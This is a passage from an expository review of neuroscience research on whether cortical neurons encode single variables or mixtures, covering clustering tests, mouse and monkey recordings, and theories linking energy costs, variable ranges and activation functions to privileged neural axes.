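All of these neurons are nonlinearly mixed. In neuron 1, for example, the cup adds 0.5 to the rate under rule 0 and 0.75 under rule 1. But the distances between conditions are the same as before, so a picture decoder still generalizes perfectly in both directions. An experimenter who classified the cells one at a time would find only nonlinear mixing and might well expect the decoder to generalize poorly.

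Bernardi and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributed to the decoders for context, value and action. Specialists, meaning neurons with a large weight in one decoder and almost none in the others, were rare in all three areas. The balance between any two weights varied almost evenly from one extreme to the other. Removing the most specialised neurons lowered CCGP about as much as removing those with the largest weights overall, so the abstract format in these areas didn't depend mainly on a few specialists.

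Qi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a similar test, that linear mixing facilitates generalization. Only the basolateral amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus had more linearly mixed neurons than expected by chance, and removing these neurons worsened generalization for both variables, even when the comparison used equal numbers of cells. But by their definition, a linearly mixed cell responds significantly to both variables, so removing one takes away more signal about them than removing a typical cell does. The geometry doesn't require such cells, since a population of only pure cells generalizes perfectly, and the other two areas each generalized one variable without an above-chance number of them.

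## How common are single-variable neurons in the rest of the cortex?

In the hidden-context task, few cells in the monkey hippocampus or prefrontal cortex specialised in one task variable, whereas a small group of cells in face patch AM each came close to tracking a single facial feature. We can't infer from either result what is normal for the cortex. Researchers who compare many regions usually ask whether each region's neurons fall into distinct groups, with similar responses within each group, and they call a population that does so categorical.

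### Testing for groups

The test starts with a response profile for each neuron, a list of numbers such as its average firing rate in each condition or its sensitivity to each variable. Each neuron becomes a point in a space with one axis per condition or variable, and neurons with similar responses lie close together. (In activity space it's the other way round, with conditions as points and neurons as axes.)

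A common way to look for groups is k-means. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until nothing changes. This divides any cloud into *k* parts, even one without gaps, so researchers also need to measure how distinct the parts are. The silhouette score compares a neuron's distance from its own group, *d*_in, with its distance from the nearest other group, *d*_out:

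*s* = (*d*_out − *d*_in) / max(*d*_in, *d*_out)

A neuron 2 units from its own group and 5 from the nearest other group scores 0.6, and one on the border between two groups scores about 0.

A high average silhouette score doesn't prove that there are groups, because cutting a long, thin cloud across the middle also gives two well-separated halves. So in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare each recorded population with random ones. They draw the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real profiles, cluster them the same way, and repeat this many times. The population counts as categorical only if its score is significantly higher than the random scores.

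This comparison can detect clustering that measures of geometry miss. When the profiles are firing rates in each condition, the distances between conditions depend only on the profiles' means and covariances, so the random populations have on average the same geometry as the real one. Any difference in clustering must come from how the responses are divided among single neurons. But the test doesn't show which variables the groups follow. Rotating the space of profiles leaves every distance between neurons unchanged, so the test detects a group that responds equally to picture and rule as easily as one that responds only to the picture.

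### A group can share a mixed profile

A categorical population therefore needn't consist of pure neurons. In the lever task, half the cells might fire at *a* + *b* and the other half at *a* − *b* + 1. The cells would form two perfect groups, but every cell would be linearly mixed. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, accordingly treat mixed selectivity as possible with or without categories.

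A population without groups can still contain pure neurons. Suppose the neurons' weights for the variables form a round Gaussian cloud, and we call a neuron nearly pure if one variable accounts for over 90 per cent of its summed squared weights. By chance, 41 per cent of neurons qualify with two variables, 15 per cent with three, and fewer than one in a thousand with eight. So if an experiment varied only two things, a report of many nearly pure cells could reflect chance. But if almost every cell were pure for one of a few variables, the cells would form groups, so a convincing failure to find groups is evidence against that.

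### The dispute over decision variables

Much of the debate over whether neurons fall into categories concerns animals making choices. In 2014 Raposo and colleagues reported that neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats formed no groups. They used a test called PAIRS, which checks whether the angles between each neuron's profile and those of its nearest neighbours are smaller than in a random population. In 2019 Hirokawa and colleagues found groups in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region behind the eyes that helps assess the value of options. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) report in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* that the rat data covered 42 conditions, which Hirokawa and colleagues reduced to 21 dimensions before finding nine clusters.

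Onken and colleagues looked for groups in the same region in two rhesus monkeys, which chose between varying amounts of two juices, A and B. The recordings covered 1,008 neurons. The analysis counted one cell's activity in one time window as a response, and 2,047 of these responses differed significantly between trial types, which are combinations of an offer and a choice.

The researchers clustered the responses without reference to any variable. They also took sets of variables from a list of ten, such as the value of juice A on offer or the value of the chosen juice, and assigned each response to the nearest variable in the set. They looked for the set whose groups best matched the original clusters. When they allowed four variables, the best set was the values of the two offers, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had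 identified the same four.

However, the match was best with only two variables: the value of A when the monkey chose A, and the value of B when it chose B. Each is an offer's value multiplied by a choice, so whether a cell that follows one of them counts as pure or nonlinearly mixed again depends on the list of variables. Onken and colleagues suggest that their method penalises extra variables and that correlations between the variables brought the groups close together. They may be right, but the result does not show which variables the groups follow.

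The evidence that there are groups at all is better, but not conclusive. When Onken and colleagues shuffled the responses among cells, separately for each trial type, the groups disappeared. But shuffling also destroys the correlations between trial types, so it would disrupt the structure even if the cells blended value and choice in smoothly varying proportions. A stricter test would compare the cells with a random population that has the same covariance. PAIRS also indicated groups in the monkey data, with an index of 0.67 (p < 0.001), but it has the same weakness unless its random population matches the covariance of the real one.

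Blanchard and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the monkey orbitofrontal cortex. Their monkeys chose between two gambles, one of which revealed its outcome early. They measured how strongly each cell responded to the stakes and to whether the gamble was informative, and found that the cells didn't concentrate along either axis. Onken and colleagues reply that one group of cells might follow the value of the informative gamble and another that of the uninformative one. Those groups would look mixed in the coordinates Blanchard and colleagues chose. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that such groups exist.

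How common single-variable neurons appear to be also depends on which cells are counted. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang used rewards to train artificial recurrent networks on several choice tasks. Most task-related units mixed variables, but when the researchers kept only the most strongly selective units, these tended to follow one variable each. A strict enough criterion can produce this result on its own. If one variable has to explain over 90 per cent of a unit's variance, an uncorrelated second variable can explain less than 10 per cent, so evenly mixed units are excluded. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, says that studies reporting specialised cells typically use a single electrode lowered into the brain, which can miss quieter cells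 nearby that respond to many things.

Some conclusions about the circuit may hold whether its neurons each represent one variable or several. Livi, Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported that different layers of the cortex in mice represent different decision variables, based on an analysis that assumed one variable per neuron. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026), they re-examined the result without that assumption and concluded that the layered organisation did not depend on it.

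### One task across the mouse cortex

The studies of decisions used different species, regions, tasks and tests, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. Posani and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one test to recordings of about 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, made during the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre for a water reward. In some blocks of trials, 80 per cent of the images appeared on the left, and in others 80 per cent appeared on the right, so a mouse could use the block to guess the side.

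A regression model estimated each neuron's sensitivity to eight variables: the image's side and contrast, the block, the mouse's choice, its outcome, and three movements (turning the wheel, whisking and licking). The researchers dropped neurons that the model couldn't predict well enough, and tested only the roughly 20 regions that still had at least 50 neurons.

Only three of the regions were significantly categorical: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex were not. Clustering tended to be weaker in regions higher in the cortical hierarchy (a rank correlation of −0.63), which orders areas from sensory to cognitive based on their anatomical connections. Clustering neurons by their firing rates in 16 conditions, instead of by the model's eight numbers, gave nearly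 the same correlation.

Unexpectedly, two of the five groups in the visual cortex followed the block, two followed whisking, and one responded to a combination of side, contrast and choice. Several of these groups also seemed to appear in the matched random data, which shows why the comparison is needed.

When the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had no groups of their own, they found significant groups across the somatomotor regions and across the whole cortex, but not across the prefrontal regions. So regions can specialise even if the neurons within each region vary continuously. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to electoral maps, which show clear clusters of places that vote alike even though each place contains a mix of opinions.

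In the same press release, Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study who also developed much of the theory in favour of mixing, says of specialised neurons, "We're saying they are the exceptions." The data support this less directly than they support the claim that groups are rare, because the test doesn't count pure neurons. The test also has less power in small samples, and the 14,000 neurons in 43 regions average about 320 per region, before the researchers removed the poorly predicted ones. On average, the model explained 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity from trial to trial, so the cells may differ, or resemble one another, in ways that the eight variables don't capture.

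A larger sample may reveal groups of neurons that a smaller one misses. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) analysed 20,000 neurons from the anterior lateral motor cortex, a single frontal area, in mice making a decision based on touch. Distinct populations coded the stimulus, the choice and the action, and the same typical response profiles recurred across mice. This area is part of the secondary motor cortex, where Posani and colleagues found no significant groups. The tasks differed, so sample size may not explain the different results, but a region that looks uniform in one experiment can evidently have groups in another.

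### Does dimensionality rise or fall towards the front?

Posani and colleagues also measured dimensionality, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activity patterns along their principal components, it is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the activity patterns span, giving less weight to dimensions with little variance. Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. The 16 conditions combined the image's side, its contrast, the block, and whether the mouse was whisking. The participation ratio rose along the hierarchy, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and was lower in regions with stronger clustering. The second result is expected mathematically, because if the neurons fall into five groups of identical cells, each group acts like one large neuron and the patterns can span at most five dimensions.

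Yet in every region, a linear decoder could separate the conditions in over 90 per cent of the possible ways. The participation ratio can still be low because weak dimensions add little to it. In the lever task, the flat square has a ratio of 2. Adding a neuron whose firing rate is *ab*/2 raises the ratio only to 2.09 but, without noise, lets a linear decoder produce all 16 labellings instead of 14. The preprint's title called the code "always high-dimensional", but the title of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 calls it "highly separable", which describes the result better.

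Recordings from macaques suggest the opposite. In one experiment, monkeys sorted stimuli into two categories by direction of motion or by colour, both of which varied continuously. A shape cue indicated which feature to use. Researchers recorded from six areas at once, including the visual areas MT and V4 and the lateral prefrontal cortex. Activity closer to the prefrontal cortex reflected the categories more and the continuous features less, and had lower dimensionality.

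The tasks could explain much of this disagreement. In the mouse analysis, the image's side and contrast had only two values each. A visual area that responds only to these has four distinct patterns across the 16 conditions, and so at most three dimensions, even if its code for natural scenes is rich. An area that also responds to the block and whisking can have up to 15 dimensions. The monkeys' visual areas had many directions and colours to represent, while their prefrontal cortex could sort these and then discard most of the differences between them. Perich makes a similar point about the motor cortex, where activity has more dimensions when animals make a wide range of movements than when they only reach from point to point.

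The same areas could also rank differently depending on how dimensionality is defined. A count of all the components that stand out from the noise would include the *ab* neuron as a full third dimension, but the neuron barely changes the participation ratio.

Human brain scans suggest that the disagreement isn't simply between rodents and primates. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* used functional MRI to measure how much each region's responses to 33 pictures differed from one another, and counted the dimensions needed to reproduce those differences. Early visual areas needed fewer dimensions than the frontoparietal and default-mode networks, as in the mice. But noise raises this count, so noisier signals in those two networks could have produced some of the gradient.

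### Axes that individuals share

A population can lack separate groups and still favour some axes over others. For example, more neurons might lie near certain directions, with no gaps between them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues looked for favoured axes in recordings from several brain systems and in artificial networks trained on natural images or sounds (*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, 2025).

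The rotation argument implies that two animals could represent the same stimuli with identical geometry even if a neuron in one had no close counterpart in the other. Khosla and colleagues found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that processed the same sense. They also report practical advantages of these axes, which could help explain why a brain might favour them.

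These results come from a conference poster and still need fuller publication, but they strengthen the case that single-neuron responses in sensory systems aren't arbitrary. They don't show that the shared axes correspond to features people can name, since every individual could share the same unnameable mixtures. They also don't directly contradict the mouse results. A truly Gaussian population would have no favoured axes, but the silhouette test only detects groups and could miss a subtler departure from the Gaussian.

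Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked at what such axes might be in two visual areas, V1 (the primary visual cortex) and V4. They recorded from two macaques for each area, showing them 7,500 to 15,000 different natural images per session. They then trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, and used this "digital twin" to search 1.2 million images for those that would excite the neuron most and least, and to generate new images that would do the same. The twins predicted the responses of 443 of 453 V1 neurons well enough to use, but only 205 of 394 V4 neurons.

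Many of these neurons fired at a moderate rate when the screen was blank. One visual feature raised a neuron's rate and a different one lowered it, and its response to other images varied roughly in proportion to their similarity to those two features. This tuning resembles that of face cells along their preferred axes, except that both ends of the axis have a recognisable feature.

Whether such a neuron follows one variable or two depends on how the features relate. Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second for a blank screen, 14 for feature A and 7 for feature B. If A and B are opposite ends of one continuum, the cell could be following a single variable. If they can appear independently, the cell is mixed, and it would fire at 11 when both are present if it adds their effects linearly. Finding the images that excite the cell most and least doesn't distinguish these cases, but showing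 the features together in varying amounts would.

The result also applies only to part of the population, because the main analyses left out neurons that responded strongly to just a few images, as well as V4 neurons that the twins predicted poorly. Karantzas and colleagues matched the images' overall contrast, but acknowledge that differences in effective contrast could still explain some of the suppression. They found the same pattern in mouse visual cortex, so it doesn't seem unique to primates.

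### When variables change together

All these analyses can misclassify cells when variables are correlated. Suppose a cell fires at 8 spikes per second when a mouse runs and 2 when it rests, wherever the mouse is. If the mouse runs for three-quarters of its time in the centre of an arena but a quarter of its time in the corners, the cell will average 6.5 spikes per second in the centre and 3.5 in the corners, so it will seem to code both speed and place. Comparing the two places only while the mouse is running removes the difference.

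In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) built a method to correct for correlated behaviours and applied it to the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice. They tested each neuron against 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction, rearing and contact with objects. About a quarter of the neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 19 per cent of those seemed selective for two or more. (Neurons recorded in several sessions count once per session.) After the correction, the number of apparently mixed neurons fell from 1,480 to 868, a 41.4 per cent drop that they attribute to correlations among the behaviours.

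That figure isn't an estimate of how much mixed selectivity is false in general. Most of the reduction came from rules the researchers had set in advance, such as giving selectivity for running precedence over selectivity for speed, and from merging selectivity for a position with selectivity for the zone around it. These rules sensibly avoid counting nearly the same variable twice, but they mostly change the list of variables, much like treating written and spoken praise as one thing. The researchers also tested 260 pairs of related variables that no rule covered, and in 92.7 per cent of them, each selectivity remained after accounting for the other variable.

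Some mixing clearly remained. The method classed 11.2 per cent of the selective neurons in the mice as mixed, while in simulations it wrongly classed 4.5 per cent of single-variable neurons that way. It can't correct for unmeasured behaviour, and it can miss links that unfold over several seconds, such as between the direction a mouse faces and the place it reaches soon afterwards. It could also miss mixing, because a weak response to a second variable may not pass its threshold.

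The problem is smaller in experiments such as the two-object task, where the experimenters presented every combination of the task variables, so the design did not correlate one variable with another. But a monkey might still shift its posture under one rule, which could make a movement-related cell look selective for the rule.

### From mice to monkeys

The mouse survey fits Miller and Fusi's earlier expectation that specialisation would be more common in primary sensory areas than in higher cortex, and it fits the rarity of specialists among monkey prefrontal cells. But we can't infer from it how common single-variable neurons are in primate cortex, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of a region. Macaque inferotemporal cortex, for example, contains face patches among areas that respond most to other stimuli. Pooling cells from all these areas would produce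 groups, as pooling the mouse somatomotor regions did, but each patch by itself might contain a continuous range of cells.

Results from the orbitofrontal cortex suggest that the task matters more than the species in determining whether neurons form distinct groups. Studies of choice found groups there in both rats and monkeys, but the mouse survey found none in the orbitofrontal region it could test. The mice judged which side an image was on, which may not require the value signals that would separate the cells.

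Rodent results about the prefrontal cortex are the hardest to apply to primates, because many anatomists think the primate lateral prefrontal cortex has no close counterpart in rodents. The most direct check is to run the matched-population test on primate recordings made during several tasks. Fusi says his team is working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to find out whether human neurons give similar results.

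## Why would a brain line up variables with single neurons?

A linear decoder works as well on a rotated code as on the original, so lining variables up with single neurons doesn't make them easier to read out. Yet a few cells in face patch AM each nearly follow one facial feature, and Khosla and colleagues found that different brains and networks share some of their axes, so something must make some directions in activity space better than others.

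### The data can't choose the axes alone

If scenes vary in a few independent ways, a learner that sees enough scenes might discover those ways and give each its own unit. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that observations alone can't guarantee this.

For example, two independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, can be turned into two new variables that are also independent and evenly spread, but that each depend on both of the old ones. One way is to stretch each old variable into a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze the results back to the range from 0 to 1. This turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.18). If only the second old variable then rises to 0.9, both new ones change, to (0.97, 0.50).

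If the old pair determines what a camera records, we can equally say that the new pair does, since we can convert the new pair back into the old one. Both accounts predict the same images with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only the images therefore can't tell which pair to recover, and a unit that follows one old variable responds to a mix of the new ones.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it doesn't show that disentangling fails in practice. Real images may have extra structure, and a learner may recover the true variables from them, but only if it has built-in biases that suit the data.

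Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods that included the β-VAE. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the well-disentangled models seemed impossible to identify without labels. The β-VAE study of face cells ranked its networks by whether they had learned the same units as each other. This may avoid the problem for faces, but it assumes that the true variables are the ones networks find repeatedly.

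### The price of a baseline

A brain's built-in preference for neurons that each encode one variable could come from the physics of neurons. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that, in a simple setting, such neurons are favoured just because firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy.

Suppose two neurons represent the variables *x* and *y*, which both average zero and range independently from −1 to 1. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so to represent *x* it fires at *x* + 1, where 1 is the smallest baseline that prevents negative rates. The theorem's measure of energy is the average squared rate, which equals the variance of the rate plus the square of its average. Since *x* averages zero, the average rate equals the baseline.

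Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one neuron follow (*x* + *y*)/√2, which falls to −1.41 when both variables are −1, so its baseline has to be 1.41. The other neuron follows (*y* − *x*)/√2 and needs the same baseline, because *x* can be 1 while *y* is −1. The rotation doesn't change the total variance or the sum of the squared weights. Only the baselines differ, and their squares add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for the pure neurons and 2 + 2 = 4 for the mixed ones. Even a 10-degree rotation raises the sum from 2 to 2.68.

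For any number of neurons, and any number of independent variables that share a variance σ² and a range from −*a* to *a*, the energy is

(1 + *a*²/σ²) · *C* + *a*² · Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |*M*_jk| |*M*_jl|

*M*_jk is neuron *j*'s weight for variable *k*. *C* is the population's total variance, which is held fixed because otherwise the neurons could save energy by falling silent. The second term multiplies each neuron's weights for different variables and adds up the products. It is zero only if each neuron has a nonzero weight for at most one variable.

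In another theorem by Whittington and colleagues, the neurons receive linear mixtures of hidden variables, and the population must predict those mixtures exactly from its own firing. A limit on the read-out weights replaces the fixed variance, since a population could otherwise fire very little and compensate with huge weights. The most efficient code again has neurons that each follow one hidden variable, provided that the variables affect the inputs equally strongly and in directions at right angles to one another. Random mixtures come close to meeting these conditions when there are many inputs and few variables.

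Both theorems allow a group of neurons to follow the same variable, because four copies of a cell, each with half the firing rate and half the read-out weight, incur the same total penalty as the original cell.

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six hidden variables. Shallow linear networks separated the variables only when activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were penalized. A preference for sparse activity, in which few units are active at once, didn't separate them. Deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative, also separated the variables. When the inputs depended on the variables nonlinearly, the early layers mixed the variables and only the later layers separated them.

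The theorems avoid the impossibility result by assuming linear mixtures, which rule out the scrambled pair in the example above. The problem returns in a nonlinear network, because the scrambled pair also ranges independently over a square and so needs the same baselines as the original pair. In the deep networks that learned from labels, the labels helped determine which variables the neurons encoded, because the output had to be a linear function of the last hidden layer. The energy argument can therefore explain why variables that a brain reads out linearly end up in separate neurons, but not why the brain reads out those variables rather than others.

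### Why range matters more than independence

Mixed neurons needed higher baselines in the square because both variables could be extreme at once, at the corners. If instead |*x*| + |*y*| is never more than 1, the possible values fill a diamond. Each variable can still reach −1 when the other is zero, so pure neurons still need baselines of 1. But (*x* + *y*)/√2 now never falls below −0.71, so mixed neurons need baselines of only 0.71.

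| Possible values of *x* and *y* | Squared baselines, pure neurons | Squared baselines, neurons mixed at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Square (both range freely) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Disc (*x*² + *y*² at most 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Diamond (\|*x*\| + \|*y*\| at most 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

If the values are evenly spread, *x* and *y* are uncorrelated in all three cases, so correlation can't explain the difference. On the diamond, *x* + *y* can take any value in its range whatever the value of *y* − *x*, and neurons use the least energy when they follow those two variables instead. On this theory, the natural variables for a neuron are the ones whose possible values together fill a rectangle, which offers an answer to the relabelling problem.

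Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when pure neurons are cheapest for any finite set of data. For two uncorrelated variables, their test goes as follows:

1. Plot the data and draw an ellipse around their average. Its half-width along each axis is the distance from that variable's average to the nearer of its two extremes.
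2. Stretch an imaginary rubber band around all the data points.
3. If the ellipse fits inside the band, the cheapest code uses only pure neurons. If any part sticks out, at least some neurons should mix.

Correlations tilt the ellipse but don't change the rest of the procedure. For the square, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. We can trim the four corners until the square is almost a regular octagon, which removes 17 per cent of its area, and pure neurons are still the most efficient. Trimming further makes mixed neurons more efficient than pure ones.

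Strongly correlated variables can still favour pure neurons. For example, *x* and *y* might each be −1 or 1 and agree nine times out of ten. All four combinations of values still occur, and Dorrell and colleagues prove that this is enough to favour pure neurons.

In a linear network, removing one critical data point was enough to turn a pure code into a mixed one. The same pattern appeared, less sharply, in nonlinear networks. One received images with a single bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden units separated them. The units mixed them more and more as Dorrell and colleagues removed corner combinations, such as the highest region number with the highest position number. Removing the combinations along the diagonal didn't cause mixing, and correlations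 that kept the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners did.

The theory's main weakness is that it gives full weight even to a corner that occurs once in a million trials, because it requires the network to reproduce every data point perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that a network ignores very improbable points if it can give up some accuracy to save energy.

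Whittington and colleagues say their principles explain why inferotemporal neurons line up with single features. But if nose width and eye spacing both follow bell curves, faces that are extreme in both will be very rare. The faces an animal has seen would then form something close to a disc, for which all axis directions are equally efficient. So the explanation depends on how facial features are distributed, even if those features are independent.

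### Place and reward in rodents

Dorrell and colleagues applied the theory to two 2019 experiments on the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that contains the grid cells. Both tested what happens to grid cells when some places offer a reward, and their results seemed to conflict. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid but left the cells purely spatial. Boccara and colleagues found that the grid warped towards the rewards, so the cells mixed place and reward.

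The grid warped in the experiment where the possible reward sites stayed fixed all day. It stayed pure in the other, where rodents alternated between looking for randomly placed rewards and going to specific rewarded sites. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to random placement, which made every combination of reward and position possible, while fixed sites excluded many of them. Whittington and colleagues had attributed it to whether reward and position were independent, but they weren't independent in either experiment. Even when the grid stayed pure, some places offered rewards much more often than others.

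To check this, they trained linear recurrent networks to output their own position and their displacement from a reward in many simulated rooms. The reward site was fixed in some rooms and random in the rest. As the share of fixed rooms rose, the networks kept position and displacement in separate units, and mixed them only when every room had a fixed site.

The simulation shows that the theory can produce both results, but it wasn't fitted to the recordings. Because there are only two experiments, some other difference between them could explain the results, such as how stereotyped the animals' paths were. The predicted all-or-nothing switch is also unlikely in a real brain, which tolerates errors. An experiment that varied the share of random rewards in the same animals would be a much stronger test.

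The theory also implies that some reported mixing may be spurious. If a brain keeps correlated variables in separate cells, an experimenter who overlooks one of the variables will misclassify the cells that encode it. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated. Every unit followed one object, but when the analysis included only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to mix those two. Correlated behaviours cause the same problem in mouse recordings, but statistical correction can't help when nobody measured the variable. Dorrell and colleagues do think some entorhinal mixing is real, because cells tuned to both position and velocity probably help update the animal's estimate of its position.

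### What random wiring provides

The energy argument applies when a population only has to convey its variables. If a simple readout also has to compute combinations such as exclusive-or, nonlinear mixing is useful, and a brain can get it without learning. A neuron with a threshold can respond to just one combination of picture and rule. If the weights and thresholds are random, different neurons will respond to different combinations.

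A network that stores each rule as a self-sustaining pattern of activity needs neurons that respond to combinations of picture and rule, because the same picture must push the network into one state under rule 0 and a different state under rule 1. Randomly connected neurons can respond this way, and on average the network needs only about three times as many as it would if the neurons were designed for the task. The number needed grows only in proportion to the number of events and rules, provided that each neuron responds to a large share of the events.

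Real circuits sometimes work like this. Whittington and colleagues give the example of the fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain structure where nearly random connections raise the dimensionality of the inputs about tenfold. In larger brains the evidence is mostly indirect. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* describes irregular, varied tuning as typical of large mammalian circuits. Random wiring would produce this tuning, but other kinds of wiring could too.

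Random wiring can even mimic some signs of organisation. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) describes a network in which many cells became selective without built-in clusters of connections. Excitatory cells were almost as likely to connect to inhibitory cells with the opposite preference (19 per cent) as to those with the same one (20 per cent). Yet the network reproduced experimental trends in how activity is correlated between cells with the same or opposite preferences. So finding these trends in a recording doesn't show that learning sorted the cells into groups.

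Random wiring only partly explained the selectivity of the prefrontal cells in the two-object task. Lindsay and colleagues could replicate the recorded pattern after adding rewiring inspired by Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together. A cell that by chance receives slightly more input from the cells for object A will tend to fire along with them, so those connections grow and its preference for A sharpens. This process doesn't favour pure cells, because a cell that starts with strong inputs for both an object and a task can strengthen both.

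### How many kinds of cell can a population have?

A few groups of identical cells can produce only low-dimensional activity, which partly explains why such groups and low-dimensional activity went together in the mouse survey. *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) reports a proof of the less obvious converse for recurrent network models. As the variance beyond the first *n* principal components of the population's activity shrinks to zero, the number of functional cell types converges to *n*.

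Thresholds give a rough idea of why. Suppose ten cells receive the same input *x*, and each fires at a rate equal to the amount by which *x* exceeds its own threshold. If all the thresholds differ, the ten response curves bend in ten different places, so no weighted sum of nine of them can reproduce the tenth. The activity spans ten dimensions even though it depends only on *x*. For it to span just two, each cell would need to have one of two thresholds, which would divide the cells into two types.

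High-dimensional activity doesn't require complicated dynamics. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* describes a solvable network whose dynamics reduce exactly to a few dimensions, even though its firing rates span many. So Langdon and Engel's result holds for firing rates but not for the inputs cells receive before the nonlinearity.

The argument doesn't apply to cells that always stay above threshold. Two hundred neurons could each fire at a rate set by a different weighted sum of picture and rule, with baselines that keep their rates above zero. Their activity would span only two dimensions, and the neurons would form no groups. The theorem can therefore hold only where the cells' responses are nonlinear within their normal range.

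Langdon and Engel confirmed the relationship in trained networks by directly controlling the dimensionality, and they report that recordings from across the mouse brain match it. They conclude that random mixing arises only when activity is high-dimensional. Their conclusion fits the mouse survey, but it comes from a conference abstract. Also, a "type" in the theorem is a shared response profile, which may itself mix variables.

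### Where artificial networks get their axes

Changing the activation function in an artificial network is the equivalent of changing the threshold of every neuron in a monkey's cortex, which experimenters can't do. Most networks apply this function to each unit separately, which treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the usual functions with new ones that single out other directions. The networks' activity then clustered only around the new directions, which is strong evidence that the activation function determines which directions activity aligns with in these networks.

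*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) addresses a question this left open: whether a function that treats all directions alike would prevent the clustering. It links discrete clustering to functions that favour some directions over others. On this account, a network has special axes before it learns anything, and training determines which features end up on them.

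The training objective can also create special axes. In Matryoshka learning, a network has to perform its task using only the first unit of its representation, then only the first two, and so on. A rotation would move information out of the early units and worsen performance. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) finds that the resulting axes follow the structure of the task, unlike principal components, which follow the variance of the data.

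Special axes might also help a network perform well. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers while pushing the units of one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Whichever layer was pushed, the classifiers pushed towards those axes were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

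The comparison has two problems. The alignment measure depends on the population's overall representation as well as its single units, so the classifiers pushed towards the reference may have just copied useful information from it. The others had to avoid a solution known to work, which could hurt them whatever the axes were. Srivastava and colleagues could isolate the effect of the axes by training classifiers to match a rotated copy of the reference network, which has the same geometry but different units.

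### Can single neurons reveal the algorithm?

If biological limits determine how neurons share out the variables, then single neurons may show how a brain solves a task. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few biological details are enough, because each of them breaks a symmetry of neural networks:

- Energy costs prevent a network from scaling its activity up or down freely.
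- Non-negative rates prevent free rotation. So do most energy costs, though not the sum of squares. In the example above, the absolute values of the weights add up to 2 for the pure neurons and 2.83 for the mixed ones.
- The cost of long connections means that neurons can't trade places freely, so similar cells tend to end up near one another.

Their main example is a version of exclusive-or with a hint. In the lever task, the hint might be a light that shows whether to press, with its brightness differing by Δ between the two answers. When Δ is large, a network with one hidden layer relies on the light and needs just two hidden neurons. When Δ is small, it uses four, one for each combination of picture and rule. Earlier work explained the change by which of the two solutions the network learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that pressure to save energy can produce the same result,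 since amplifying a faint light would require large weights.

The hidden neurons would show which method the network was using, but in this case the distances between conditions would too. A network that relies on the light responds identically to the two conditions in which the monkey should press, while one with a neuron for each combination responds differently to each. Whittington and Dorrell accept that single neurons aren't the only way to identify an algorithm. They also describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", especially in vision, where researchers often don't know what the task is.

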